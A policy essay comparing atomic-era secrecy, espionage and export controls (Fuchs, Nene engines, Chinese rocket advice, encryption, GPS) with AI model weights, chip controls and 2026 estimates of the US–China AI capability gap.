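These levels resembled the rules inside the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided the work so that most people knew only what their own task required. The rules were looser at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought physicists would solve problems faster if they could discuss them.

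Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who spied for the Soviet Union throughout his time on the US atomic bomb project, arrived with the British mission under the Quebec Agreement. The British vouched for him, and the Americans accepted this without their own inquiry, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Fuchs was one of three British scientists with full access to Columbia's work on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the rare form of uranium used in bombs. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Oppenheimer drew him into discussions of every part of the project, so he knew more than most of his colleagues, according to *Klaus Fuchs* in the London Review of Books.

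### Bohr's proposal to tell Stalin

Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, wanted the Americans and British to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. He hoped early consultation would build enough trust for international control. In a memorandum of July 1944, which the Atomic Heritage Foundation reproduces, he warned that any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". Roosevelt met with him at length that August, as Bohr recounted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*.

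Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the proposal on 19 September. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), named after the British code name for the project, they agreed to keep the matter in "the utmost secrecy". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. By then Fuchs, a Soviet spy, had been at Los Alamos for about a month.

Other advisers shared part of Bohr's view. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* telling Roosevelt that the science would become public after the war, and that he hoped the Russians would join the discussion. In 1945 an official committee recommended telling Stalin that the United States had a bomb and knew the Soviet Union was working on one. But at the Potsdam conference that July, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a weapon of unusual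 destructive force.

Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr's view but changed his mind. He told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans said, and might have taken candour as a threat. But he still thinks a franker statement at Potsdam would have been better, because it might have reduced the damage the bomb did to US-Soviet relations. It would also have revealed little, since Soviet spies had already reported that a test was due in July. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned his modest research programme into a crash project. The two governments did not seriously discuss the bomb until June 1946.

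### The Smyth Report and the plans for control

A few days after bombing Nagasaki, the US Army published a book explaining how it had made the bomb. The book, now known as the Smyth Report, is the official history that blamed Joliot-Curie's refusal on a journal letter. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on the blog Restricted Data that scientists wanted it published so citizens would have the facts, while the army wanted it to mark the limit of what anyone could say. Groves allowed the general picture, such as which methods of making the bomb material had worked, because he expected newspapers to work it out anyway, but he held back the technical details. *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, by the Princeton physicist von Hippel, defends the report as a genuine attempt to release what was safe.

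Critics at the time objected that the general picture was the valuable part. They argued that a country that knows which methods succeed can skip the failures, and its engineers will discover the details as they go. Soviet scientists did use the report to choose between approaches. Censors had cut a sentence about a fault in the American reactors from the second American edition, but the careful Soviet translation included it. Wellerstein treats this as a case of secrecy drawing attention to the secret. However, a reader of his blog found the sentence in the British edition too, so the translators may have taken it from there without noticing the cut.

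The United States next tried to bring the whole technology under international control. In March 1946 a panel of experts argued in the Acheson-Lilienthal report that inspection alone would fail, because a country could use the same mines and plants for electricity or for bombs. The panel proposed that an international authority own the mines and the dangerous plants, so that everyone would know if a government seized a plant. Countries would run only the safer plants.

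Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan at the United Nations that June, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first, and the talks deadlocked. Stalin suspected that the plan would make the American monopoly permanent, and a country that is behind has good reason to distrust a plan that would keep it behind. According to The New York Review of Books, Stalin would have rejected the plan even without the clause on vetoes.

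### Cutting off Britain

In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a category of secret called "restricted data". In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, Wellerstein (2012) calls the category new and sweeping. It covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons and their materials, no matter who discovered it, and it had no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret.

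The two governments were already quarrelling about what they had promised each other. In November 1945 Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, had signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this entitled Britain to American help with its reactors, since it had given up its own wartime work to support the American project. Truman replied that the words covered only basic science. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, adds that American officials worried about plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

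Britain had some leverage because it and the United States shared the uranium they bought. From July 1946 each took half of the new ore, and stocks piled up in Britain while American plants ran short. In January 1948 the United States obtained most of the ore in return for cooperation in nine agreed areas. The new arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its say over the use of the bomb.

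Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, under the direction of William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos. The Act had probably delayed Britain, but British scientists could still use what they remembered. Congress changed the law in the 1950s, and the two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958. The case for withholding atomic information from Britain was weaker than for the Soviet Union, since Britain was an ally and clearly able to build a bomb without help.

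### What the spies passed on

The most valuable spy was Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. He also passed on the theory of gaseous diffusion and the fact that plutonium atoms often split spontaneously. Soviet physicists could not have measured this splitting at the time because they had no plutonium. It meant that a simple bomb that fires two pieces of plutonium together would explode only weakly, so the designers had to use implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once.

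Several others contributed:

- Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, began passing information about the bomb in late 1944, when he was 19. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned of his role only in the 1990s.
- David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, supplied sketches of the moulds for the explosives.
- Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, handed over uranium samples and a general report on what he knew.

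American estimates of how much time the espionage saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had saved it between one and two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that four people together had saved it at least 18 months. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists, which also counted perhaps ten other, unknown sources, cited estimates of about two years.

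The agreement is less impressive than it seems, because American officials in 1951 knew little about the Soviet project. The committee's list of four people omitted Hall and included Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, though the committee could not show that he had spied before then.

Spying could save time only on tasks that were holding up the project. The Soviet Union had a description of the bomb for more than four years before it tested a close copy, so design was not the main delay. The warning about plutonium may have saved more time. Los Alamos discovered the problem in 1944, after a reactor had produced samples, and then needed about a year to make an implosion bomb. Without Fuchs and Hall, the Soviet project might have faced the same delay after its reactors were already running. Spying could therefore plausibly have saved a year or two, though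 nobody can test this.

Stolen research also caused problems. The Soviet scientists had to check Fuchs's description because he might have been mistaken or deceived. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, could not tell most colleagues where his information came from, so many thought he had remarkable intuition. Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that proved unworkable, and *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) reports that Soviet scientists worked on the same approach until early 1954. Their first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, was largely their own design.

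### Uranium and factories

An atomic bomb needs either plutonium, which is made in reactors, or uranium with a greatly increased share of one rare form. That form makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Both routes require a great deal of ore and very large plants.

Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium ore. By the end of the war, a joint purchasing body under his control held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, according to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. American forces also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to become Soviet territory, and Groves had a uranium plant near Berlin bombed. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium for its project.

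Soviet scientists searching Germany that year found 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide. Kurchatov thought the find saved a year on the first experimental reactor, about as much time as American officials thought Fuchs had saved. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Uranium turned out to be fairly common, and few people had looked for it before because it had few uses.

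According to official figures Holloway gives, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in 1951. About half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium, and over 200,000 worked in construction. Prisoners did some of the mining and construction. In early 1945, the project had employed at most about 1,000 people.

The dates also suggest that the supply of materials limited how fast the work could go. Kurchatov's experimental reactor started in December 1946, and the first reactor for making plutonium started in June 1948. The bomb test followed 14 months later, on 29 August 1949, although Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. Enriched uranium took even longer. The first supplies came in 1951, even though Fuchs had provided the theory of the enrichment process.

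The date of the first Soviet bomb was still hard to predict. In late 1945 Groves's estimates ranged from five to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz expected a bomb in about 1951. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible was mid-1950. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves was right that ore and industry would be the hard part, but he did not allow for Stalin's willingness to put the bomb ahead of everything else in a ruined country.

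### How AI writers use the comparison

People worried about AI have studied this history since at least 2014, when Grace interviewed the historian Alex Wellerstein for MIRI, an early AI safety institute, and asked him about Szilard's patents (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, brought the comparison to a wider audience and urged the United States to lock down its AI laboratories. Aschenbrenner retold the graphite story to argue that a few research secrets could decide a race, and that companies were leaving theirs open to Chinese spies. He expected the government to take over the most advanced work within a few years.

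*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends borrowing from the control of nuclear materials, by tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium and by keeping the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other hostile groups. But it opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argues that China would notice the project and might sabotage it.

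In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence at all. They accept for the sake of argument that it would give its owner overwhelming military power, but argue that this would give a rival a strong motive to attack before the other side finished. Racing would also leave less time to keep the system under control, and even a successful project would put dangerous power in a few hands. They conclude that both countries would do better to cooperate. Their argument depends on each side being able to check that the other has stopped, and the Acheson-Lilienthal panel had found such checks difficult even for mines and factories.

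| In the 1940s | In AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Prospectors can find more ore, while chips need rare factories; but customers can rent chips from abroad |
| The bomb's design | Training code and research methods | Similar: the recipient still needs engineers and an industry |
| A finished bomb | Model weights | Anyone with the file can copy the weights at almost no cost |
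| A secret state project | Private companies | Companies need customers, investors and publicity |
| No civilian use for a bomb | Everyday use by businesses and the public | Secrecy would take away a product people already use |

Model weights fit the comparison worst, although writers often call them the AI equivalent of atomic secrets. Fuchs's description was a set of instructions, and the Soviet Union needed four years and hundreds of thousands of workers to carry them out. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can run it the same day on a few dozen chips. They can also test it directly, whereas Soviet scientists could not be sure that Fuchs's description was accurate. The Soviet case therefore doesn't show that someone who steals weights would need years to benefit.

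The comparison works better for training methods. Whoever steals a method still needs chips and skilled staff to use it, and an early idea may turn out to be wrong, as the hydrogen bomb research did. Aschenbrenner's graphite example is reasonable here, but that secret mattered partly because the Germans did not correct a mistake of their own. AI researchers can usually test an idea on a small model within days, so they would probably correct a similar mistake sooner.

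Groves's experience with uranium gives some support for controlling chips. A shortage of materials appears to have delayed the Soviet Union more than a lack of designs did. Chips may be easier to control than ore, because a country can discover new deposits of ore. But the delay was shorter than Groves expected, and a government that makes chipmaking its first priority may also catch up sooner than its rivals expect. Chips also differ from plutonium in that even a small number can do harm, whereas a bomb requires a minimum amount of plutonium.

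AI faces the same problem Szilard had with Joliot-Curie. A voluntary agreement to withhold something fails if one capable group declines, and that group may have honest reasons, such as a belief in openness or a need for funding. In 2026 the groups that would have to agree include Chinese developers who publish their weights as a business strategy. Breit's committee succeeded because most physicists submitting papers feared the same enemy, and because nearly every important American physics paper passed through a few journals, a bottleneck that AI publication doesn't have.

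In 1942, Flerov had to infer from missing papers that a bomb project existed. Rivals now have less need for such inferences because AI companies announce what their models can do. These announcements have an effect like that of the Hiroshima bombing, which showed every government that an atomic bomb would work. Once a company shows that a model can find and exploit software flaws, its rivals know this is possible and can spend money on it with more confidence.

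The Fuchs case shows the risk of relying on a partner's security checks. The Americans accepted British vetting, and need-to-know rules failed because Fuchs was a trusted insider with good reasons to know almost everything. An AI company also relies on other people's checks when it places weights with a cloud provider or gives a contractor access to a restricted model. Anthropic ran into this problem when outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier.

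The Atomic Energy Act is a poor model for AI law. Congress could make a whole field secret in 1946 because atomic bombs had no commercial market. The nearest equivalent for AI, the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, cut off ordinary customers along with potential spies. A similar law could more easily cover models that companies have built but not released, since nobody outside those companies depends on them yet. Even then, British scientists and firms would have the same reason to build their own as they had in 1946.

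## What happened when other sensitive technology was sold to rivals or withheld from them?

Four other cases involved technology that, unlike the atomic bomb, had civilian as well as military uses. Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and American companies advised Chinese rocket makers in the 1990s. The United States tried to stop exports of strong encryption software in the same decade, and it let the whole world use its GPS navigation signal. The results depended mainly on whether the recipient could copy the technology, whether the supplier could still control it afterwards, and how close the recipient was to having a substitute.

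### British jet engines for the Soviet Union

In spring 1946 the Soviet government ordered 20 Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent jet engines. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the order came with a threat that a refusal could further harm relations and end Britain's hopes of buying Soviet timber. Moscow also asked for the right to manufacture the engines.

According to the fullest official account, a British parliamentary debate in Hansard (1953), Clement Attlee's Labour government withheld an export licence for jet engines for months on security grounds, then gave way that autumn under Soviet pressure. It refused to sell the manufacturing rights, which it had classed as secret in July. Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* says that Attlee also offered a production licence. That is probably wrong, because the account in Hansard comes from A. R. W. Low, a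 Conservative minister who was attacking Labour's decision and would gladly have mentioned such an offer.

Hansard (1948) records that Rolls-Royce got permission to sell the Soviet Union 10 Nene engines in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947. Another 30 Derwents brought the total to 55 engines. The government said that refusing a licence would have gone against its general export policy (Hansard, 1948). The Air Ministry also thought Rolls-Royce would stay several steps ahead of any buyer. But the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, burst out at one meeting, "How mad we are!", and warned that the Soviet Union might produce copies within three to five years.

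The Soviet Union promised to use the engines only for non-military purposes, but Britain could not enforce the promise after delivery. Artem Mikoyan, whose design bureau made the MiG fighters, had been in the delegation that visited Rolls-Royce. His engineers put Nene engines into prototypes of the MiG-15, which first flew on 31 December 1947. By October 1949, just under three years after the first delivery, the fighter had reached Soviet squadrons, and Soviet factories were producing an almost exact copy of the engine in quantity.

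In the 1953 debate, the Labour MP George Wigg argued that the real secret was the know-how, which a buyer could not get from an engine. He had a point, since the first Soviet copies, made with poor materials and imprecise machining, ran for only hours before failing. But Soviet factories were improving quickly, partly because they had copied American B-29 bombers that had landed in Siberia. Seventeen Soviet engineers also trained at the Rolls-Royce factory in Derby to maintain the Nenes. The Nene produced about 5,000 pounds of thrust. A later Soviet version, the VK-1, had larger combustion chambers and produced 6,000 pounds, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Russian VK-1 Jet*.

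The MiG-15 appeared over Korea in November 1950. On one day in October 1951, MiGs brought down six of nine B-29s, and from November the bombers flew only at night.

Low estimated that the sale had cut Britain's lead in jet engines by about two years. A two-year delay would have brought the MiG-15 to its squadrons in about October 1951, the month of the disastrous raid. The sale therefore probably affected the first year of the air war considerably. Low had a political motive for a high estimate, but his opponents' claim that the Soviet Union had learned nothing was less credible. Hansard (1951) reports that captured MiG-15 parts came from copies of the Nene, some with increased thrust.

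Without the Nene, Soviet designers would have had to rely on captured German engines or their own, and neither was a good substitute in 1946. The Nene had twice the power of any German engine, according to History of War's *Early Soviet Jet Fighter Development*, and the Soviet designs were weaker still. But a good substitute was only a few years away. In May 1954 Moscow displayed large bombers with more advanced engines, which appeared more powerful than the Avon engines in Britain's newest airliner.

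By then, Britain had learned to attach stricter conditions. Before exporting that airliner, the Comet, it planned to require British technicians to do all scheduled maintenance on British territory for an engine's first 18 months. Spare engines kept abroad would stay in British-owned and supervised buildings. American officials objected that airlines would care more about profits than precautions, though one US negotiator privately admitted to pressure from American aircraft makers, who were years behind. A series of crashes grounded the Comet in 1954, before the conditions could be tested.

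### American advice to Chinese rocket makers

In the 1990s, American companies launched satellites on China's Long March rockets because the launches were cheap. The companies had licences to send the satellites, but not to help improve the rockets, which use much of the same technology as ballistic missiles. This restriction was hard to follow when a rocket failed, because the satellite makers and their insurers wanted to know why before risking another launch.

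Hughes lost satellites on Chinese Long March rockets in 1992 and 1995. Its engineers concluded that the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during launch, had collapsed, and they told the Chinese how to correct it. The company said a Defense Department monitor had approved each disclosure after the first failure. The monitor doubted this, and nobody could produce complete records. After the second failure, a Commerce Department official approved the release of information because he mistakenly thought the fairing was part of the satellite.

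Loral became involved after a Long March 3B carrying one of its satellites crashed 22 seconds into its flight in February 1996. The crash destroyed a nearby village. China reported six deaths, while other estimates were around 100. The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999), part of what became known as the Cox Report after the committee's chairman, Christopher Cox, describes what followed:

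1. Chinese investigators blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the rocket's guidance unit.
2. Insurers demanded an independent review. A Loral vice-president led it, with engineers from Loral, Hughes and European companies.
3. The reviewers found that the broken wire did not sufficiently explain the flight data. They suggested two other places to look and recommended testing all three possibilities.
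4. The Chinese engineers ran the tests, rejected their own explanation and traced the fault to a power amplifier in another part of the unit.

Loral faxed the reviewers' report to China in May 1996 without a licence. A Defense Department analyst found out by reading a trade newspaper.

The committee concluded that China had gained significant benefits, which would probably make its rockets and missiles more reliable. A team from several government agencies worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose failures, since they could use those methods in every missile programme. The Congressional Research Service (2001) reported that at least three classified studies had also found harm to national security.

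Public argument often left out the limits of the harm. The House Select Committee itself reported that US officials agreed any missile improvement from Hughes's advice would be in reliability, not range or accuracy. China's deployed missiles did not use fairings. Loral called the harm minimal. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the wider Cox Report for factual errors and inflammatory language. The Chinese government said it had never reinforced the fairing and that later launches had succeeded anyway.

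China would probably have found the guidance fault without Loral, since its engineers already suspected the right unit and had the flight data. The agencies' team said only that the review might have helped the engineers find it sooner. After the 1996 crash, China reported 28 successful launches in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The American advice may have helped, but so may China's own efforts to improve quality, and the launch record doesn't show how much each contributed.

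The companies said they had never tried to hide their help. The Los Angeles Times' *The System Takes Heat for Possible Transfer of Secrets* noted that Commerce had licensed three satellites without requiring a military monitor. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. Lockheed Martin had settled for $13 million in 2000 over separate help with a Chinese rocket motor.

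Congress reacted more broadly, returning satellite licensing to the State Department from March 1999. The department treated commercial satellites as weapons even when the customer was an ally. A European manufacturer began advertising satellites that China could launch because they contained no controlled American parts. In a 2007 government survey, American space companies blamed export controls for nearly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales. Some of their losses had other causes, including a slump in telecommunications and better European competitors. Congress allowed looser rules for most commercial satellites in 2013, but kept the ban on sending them to China.

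### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, which it classed as a munition, so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign communications. Only weak versions, usually with 40-bit keys, were easy for American companies to export.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher used his institute's machines to break the 40-bit export version of Netscape's web encryption in eight days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke one in less than three days. Foreign customers could see that the exported products were inadequate.

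The government also struggled to stop the strong versions from leaving the country. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which people could export freely. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program.

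The distinction between paper and disk was difficult to defend. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Philip Karn that he could export a textbook on cryptography but not a disk containing the code printed in it. Karn sued, and a judge sided with the government. In another case, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that source code was speech, so requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals panel agreed in May 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so no final ruling struck down the controls.

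Foreign competition probably mattered at least as much. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies were losing sales to these products, and export controls weren't making foreign governments' messages any easier to read. In January 2000, the US government let companies export strong encryption products to most customers once the products had been reviewed, and it lifted most restrictions on exporting published source code.

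The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption to ordinary users, who relied on whatever came with their browsers. But foreign governments and criminals who cared about secrecy could get strong encryption elsewhere. The weakened versions also put users at risk long afterwards, including Americans. In 2015 researchers found an attack, called FREAK, that could trick a modern browser into using the old export-grade keys, which many websites still accepted.

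### GPS and its substitutes

The US military built GPS, a system of satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver uses each signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite, and needs four satellites to fix its position. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians free use of GPS.

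The US military kept an advantage in GPS through "selective availability", which added small, changing timing errors to the civilian signal. An error of 100 billionths of a second shifts a measured distance by about 30 metres. This limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres, while military receivers could remove the errors with a secret key.

Users got around selective availability with stations at known locations, which measured the error and broadcast corrections to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations for ships, correcting errors that another part of the government had added. During the 1991 Gulf War, the military switched selective availability off because many of its own troops were using civilian receivers.

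President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals in May 2000, and accuracy improved to roughly 10 to 20 metres. But Europe still worried about depending on GPS, because the United States could jam the signal over a particular region and foreign governments had no say in when it did so. The European Commission had proposed a separate system, Galileo, in 1999, and European ministers approved it in 2002. Europe also wanted the industrial contracts.

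China's reasons for building its own system, BeiDou, were more plainly military. Chinese officers later said that the army lost track of two missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996 and suspected American interference with GPS. No public evidence confirms this, and China had already approved BeiDou in 1994, so the incident, if it happened, could have strengthened the case for the system but not started it. China also joined Galileo in 2003, then put more effort into BeiDou after Europe kept it out of sensitive work.

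Both substitutes took a long time to build. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, 17 years after the Commission's proposal, and China completed the global version of BeiDou in 2020. Until those systems were ready, the United States kept its users and could still deny them service. China would probably have built BeiDou even if the United States had never degraded the GPS signal, since an army can hardly rely on a rival's satellites in a war. Europe had no comparable quarrel with Washington, so Galileo is better evidence that a supplier's power to withdraw a service encourages others to build substitutes.

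### Where AI models fit

| Item | Could the recipient copy it? | Could the supplier control it afterwards? | Was a substitute near? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nene engine | Yes, in about three years | No | A few years away |
| Rocket advice | Yes, by learning it | No | Probably near; China had the data |
| Encryption software | Yes, at once | No | Already available abroad |
| GPS signal | No; a rival had to launch its own satellites | Yes, though users could correct small errors | More than a decade away |
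| Hosted access to a model | Partly, through distillation | Yes, but not past answers | Months behind for many tasks |
| Model weights | Yes, at once | No, unless the hardware enforces it | The same |
| Training know-how | Yes, given chips and skilled staff | No | Varies with the method |

Hosted access is most like GPS, because the supplier can degrade or end the service. The June 2026 order against Anthropic went further than selective availability did. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy. These customers now have a reason to look for alternatives, much as Europe did with GPS, but they can switch much sooner because open-weight models already exist.

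Those alternatives do not match the best closed models at every task. In the British and American tests of July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards. Zhipu's later progress in building exploits suggests that this gap may not last long. GPS also had no equivalent of distillation, since a customer could use the signal for years without learning how to build a satellite.

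Selling model weights would combine the main risks of selling the Nene jet engine and encryption software. The buyer of a Nene needed years to manufacture copies, which gave Britain some time to develop better engines. A seller of weights would have no such delay because the buyer could copy the file immediately. A promise of civilian use would be as hard to enforce as the Soviet promise about the Nene, and harder to check, because a model running on a closed network has no parts that could be captured and examined. Conditions like those Britain planned for the Comet, with the supplier keeping custody of the equipment, would help only if the buyer never received the file.

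The failure of encryption controls is weaker evidence against controls on model weights than people sometimes suggest. Encryption software was easy to copy, but a skilled programmer anywhere could also write a strong program from published methods. Replacing a frontier model costs far more, so a control on weights could hold for as long as no capable developer publishes an equivalent. Bernstein's legal argument also fits weights less well, because programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, and nobody reads a file of trillions of numbers that way.

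Advice on training AI models could help a rival in the same way the rocket advice did. The Chinese engineers gained from a few suggestions because they already had the rocket, the data and the staff to run the tests. An AI company with its own chips and researchers could similarly save months if someone told it why a training run had failed. Companies can also end up giving such help in the course of ordinary business. Loral set itself a deadline for the failure review because it had to decide whether to launch another satellite on a Chinese rocket. An AI company that installs a model in a foreign partner's data centre would have a similar reason to help when something breaks, and its engineers might explain more than its licence allows.

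## Does refusing access keep a rival behind?

In late 2026 the best American models were about three to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on the test. Refusing to share a model can preserve part of that lead, but not for long. About five months after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, it found that a Chinese open-weight model built exploits almost as well.

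Whether such a delay is worth having depends on its purpose. The usual argument for refusing Chinese companies has five steps:

1. American models are better than Chinese ones.
2. This lead makes the United States and its allies safer.
3. Chinese companies would close part of the gap if they could use American models.
4. American companies and officials can keep them out.
5. Keeping them out costs less than it gains.

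Anthropic reasoned much like this when it barred Chinese-owned customers in 2025, as did Chris McGuire in criticising weak export controls.

### How far ahead American models are

Researchers usually measure the American lead over China in months. They find the earliest American model that matched a newer Chinese model on the same tests, then count the time between the two.

The largest of the main 2026 estimates comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April and found it about eight months behind. Its method treats AI models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

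p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulty of the tasks together, using the models' results on 16 benchmarks. A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.

On CAISI's published scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, while GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

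In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The model starts from a known flaw and gets credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is running code of the attacker's choice, which can give the attacker control of the target.

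Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, higher than Zhipu's GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent, but it did not reach the last stage in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models reached it in an average of 20. Kimi K3's overall hacking score had a wide margin of error because it was based only on ExploitBench.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic's test conditions probably differed from the two institutes', so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the best Chinese open-weight model had gone from no complete exploits to nearly matching Mythos Preview in about a month.

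### Why the estimates differ

Two other estimates seem to conflict with each other and with CAISI's estimate of eight months. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind overall.

The estimates differ partly because researchers stop counting at different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka's figure of 93 days includes the 29 days after that. Epoch AI also counted up to the date it published its estimate, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out. CAISI put the same model only about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI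 probably counted up to the model's release, as it had for V4 Pro. If so, the two estimates for GLM-5.3 nearly agree.

| Estimate | Chinese model | Abilities tested | Published lag | Approximate lag at the model's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | 8 months | 8 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 4 months | 4 months |
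| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | 4 to 5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months | 2 months |

The choice of tests matters even more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it was 2.2 months behind on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka used a related index from the same firm, which helps explain why his estimate is so low.

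CAISI included some tests that no developer could have seen. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, V4 Pro solved 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, or accidentally train on its answers, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

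The lag also varies by subject. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, to be about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, but as good at hacking as one from February 2026.

These estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones that customers can buy, so they miss Chinese models with private weights and unreleased American models. They also hold only if the user has enough hardware. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top model on one index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

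It is unclear whether the lead is growing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap in hacking narrowed from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven months in mid-2026. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average overall gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites a lead of roughly seven months and suggests it may be widening.

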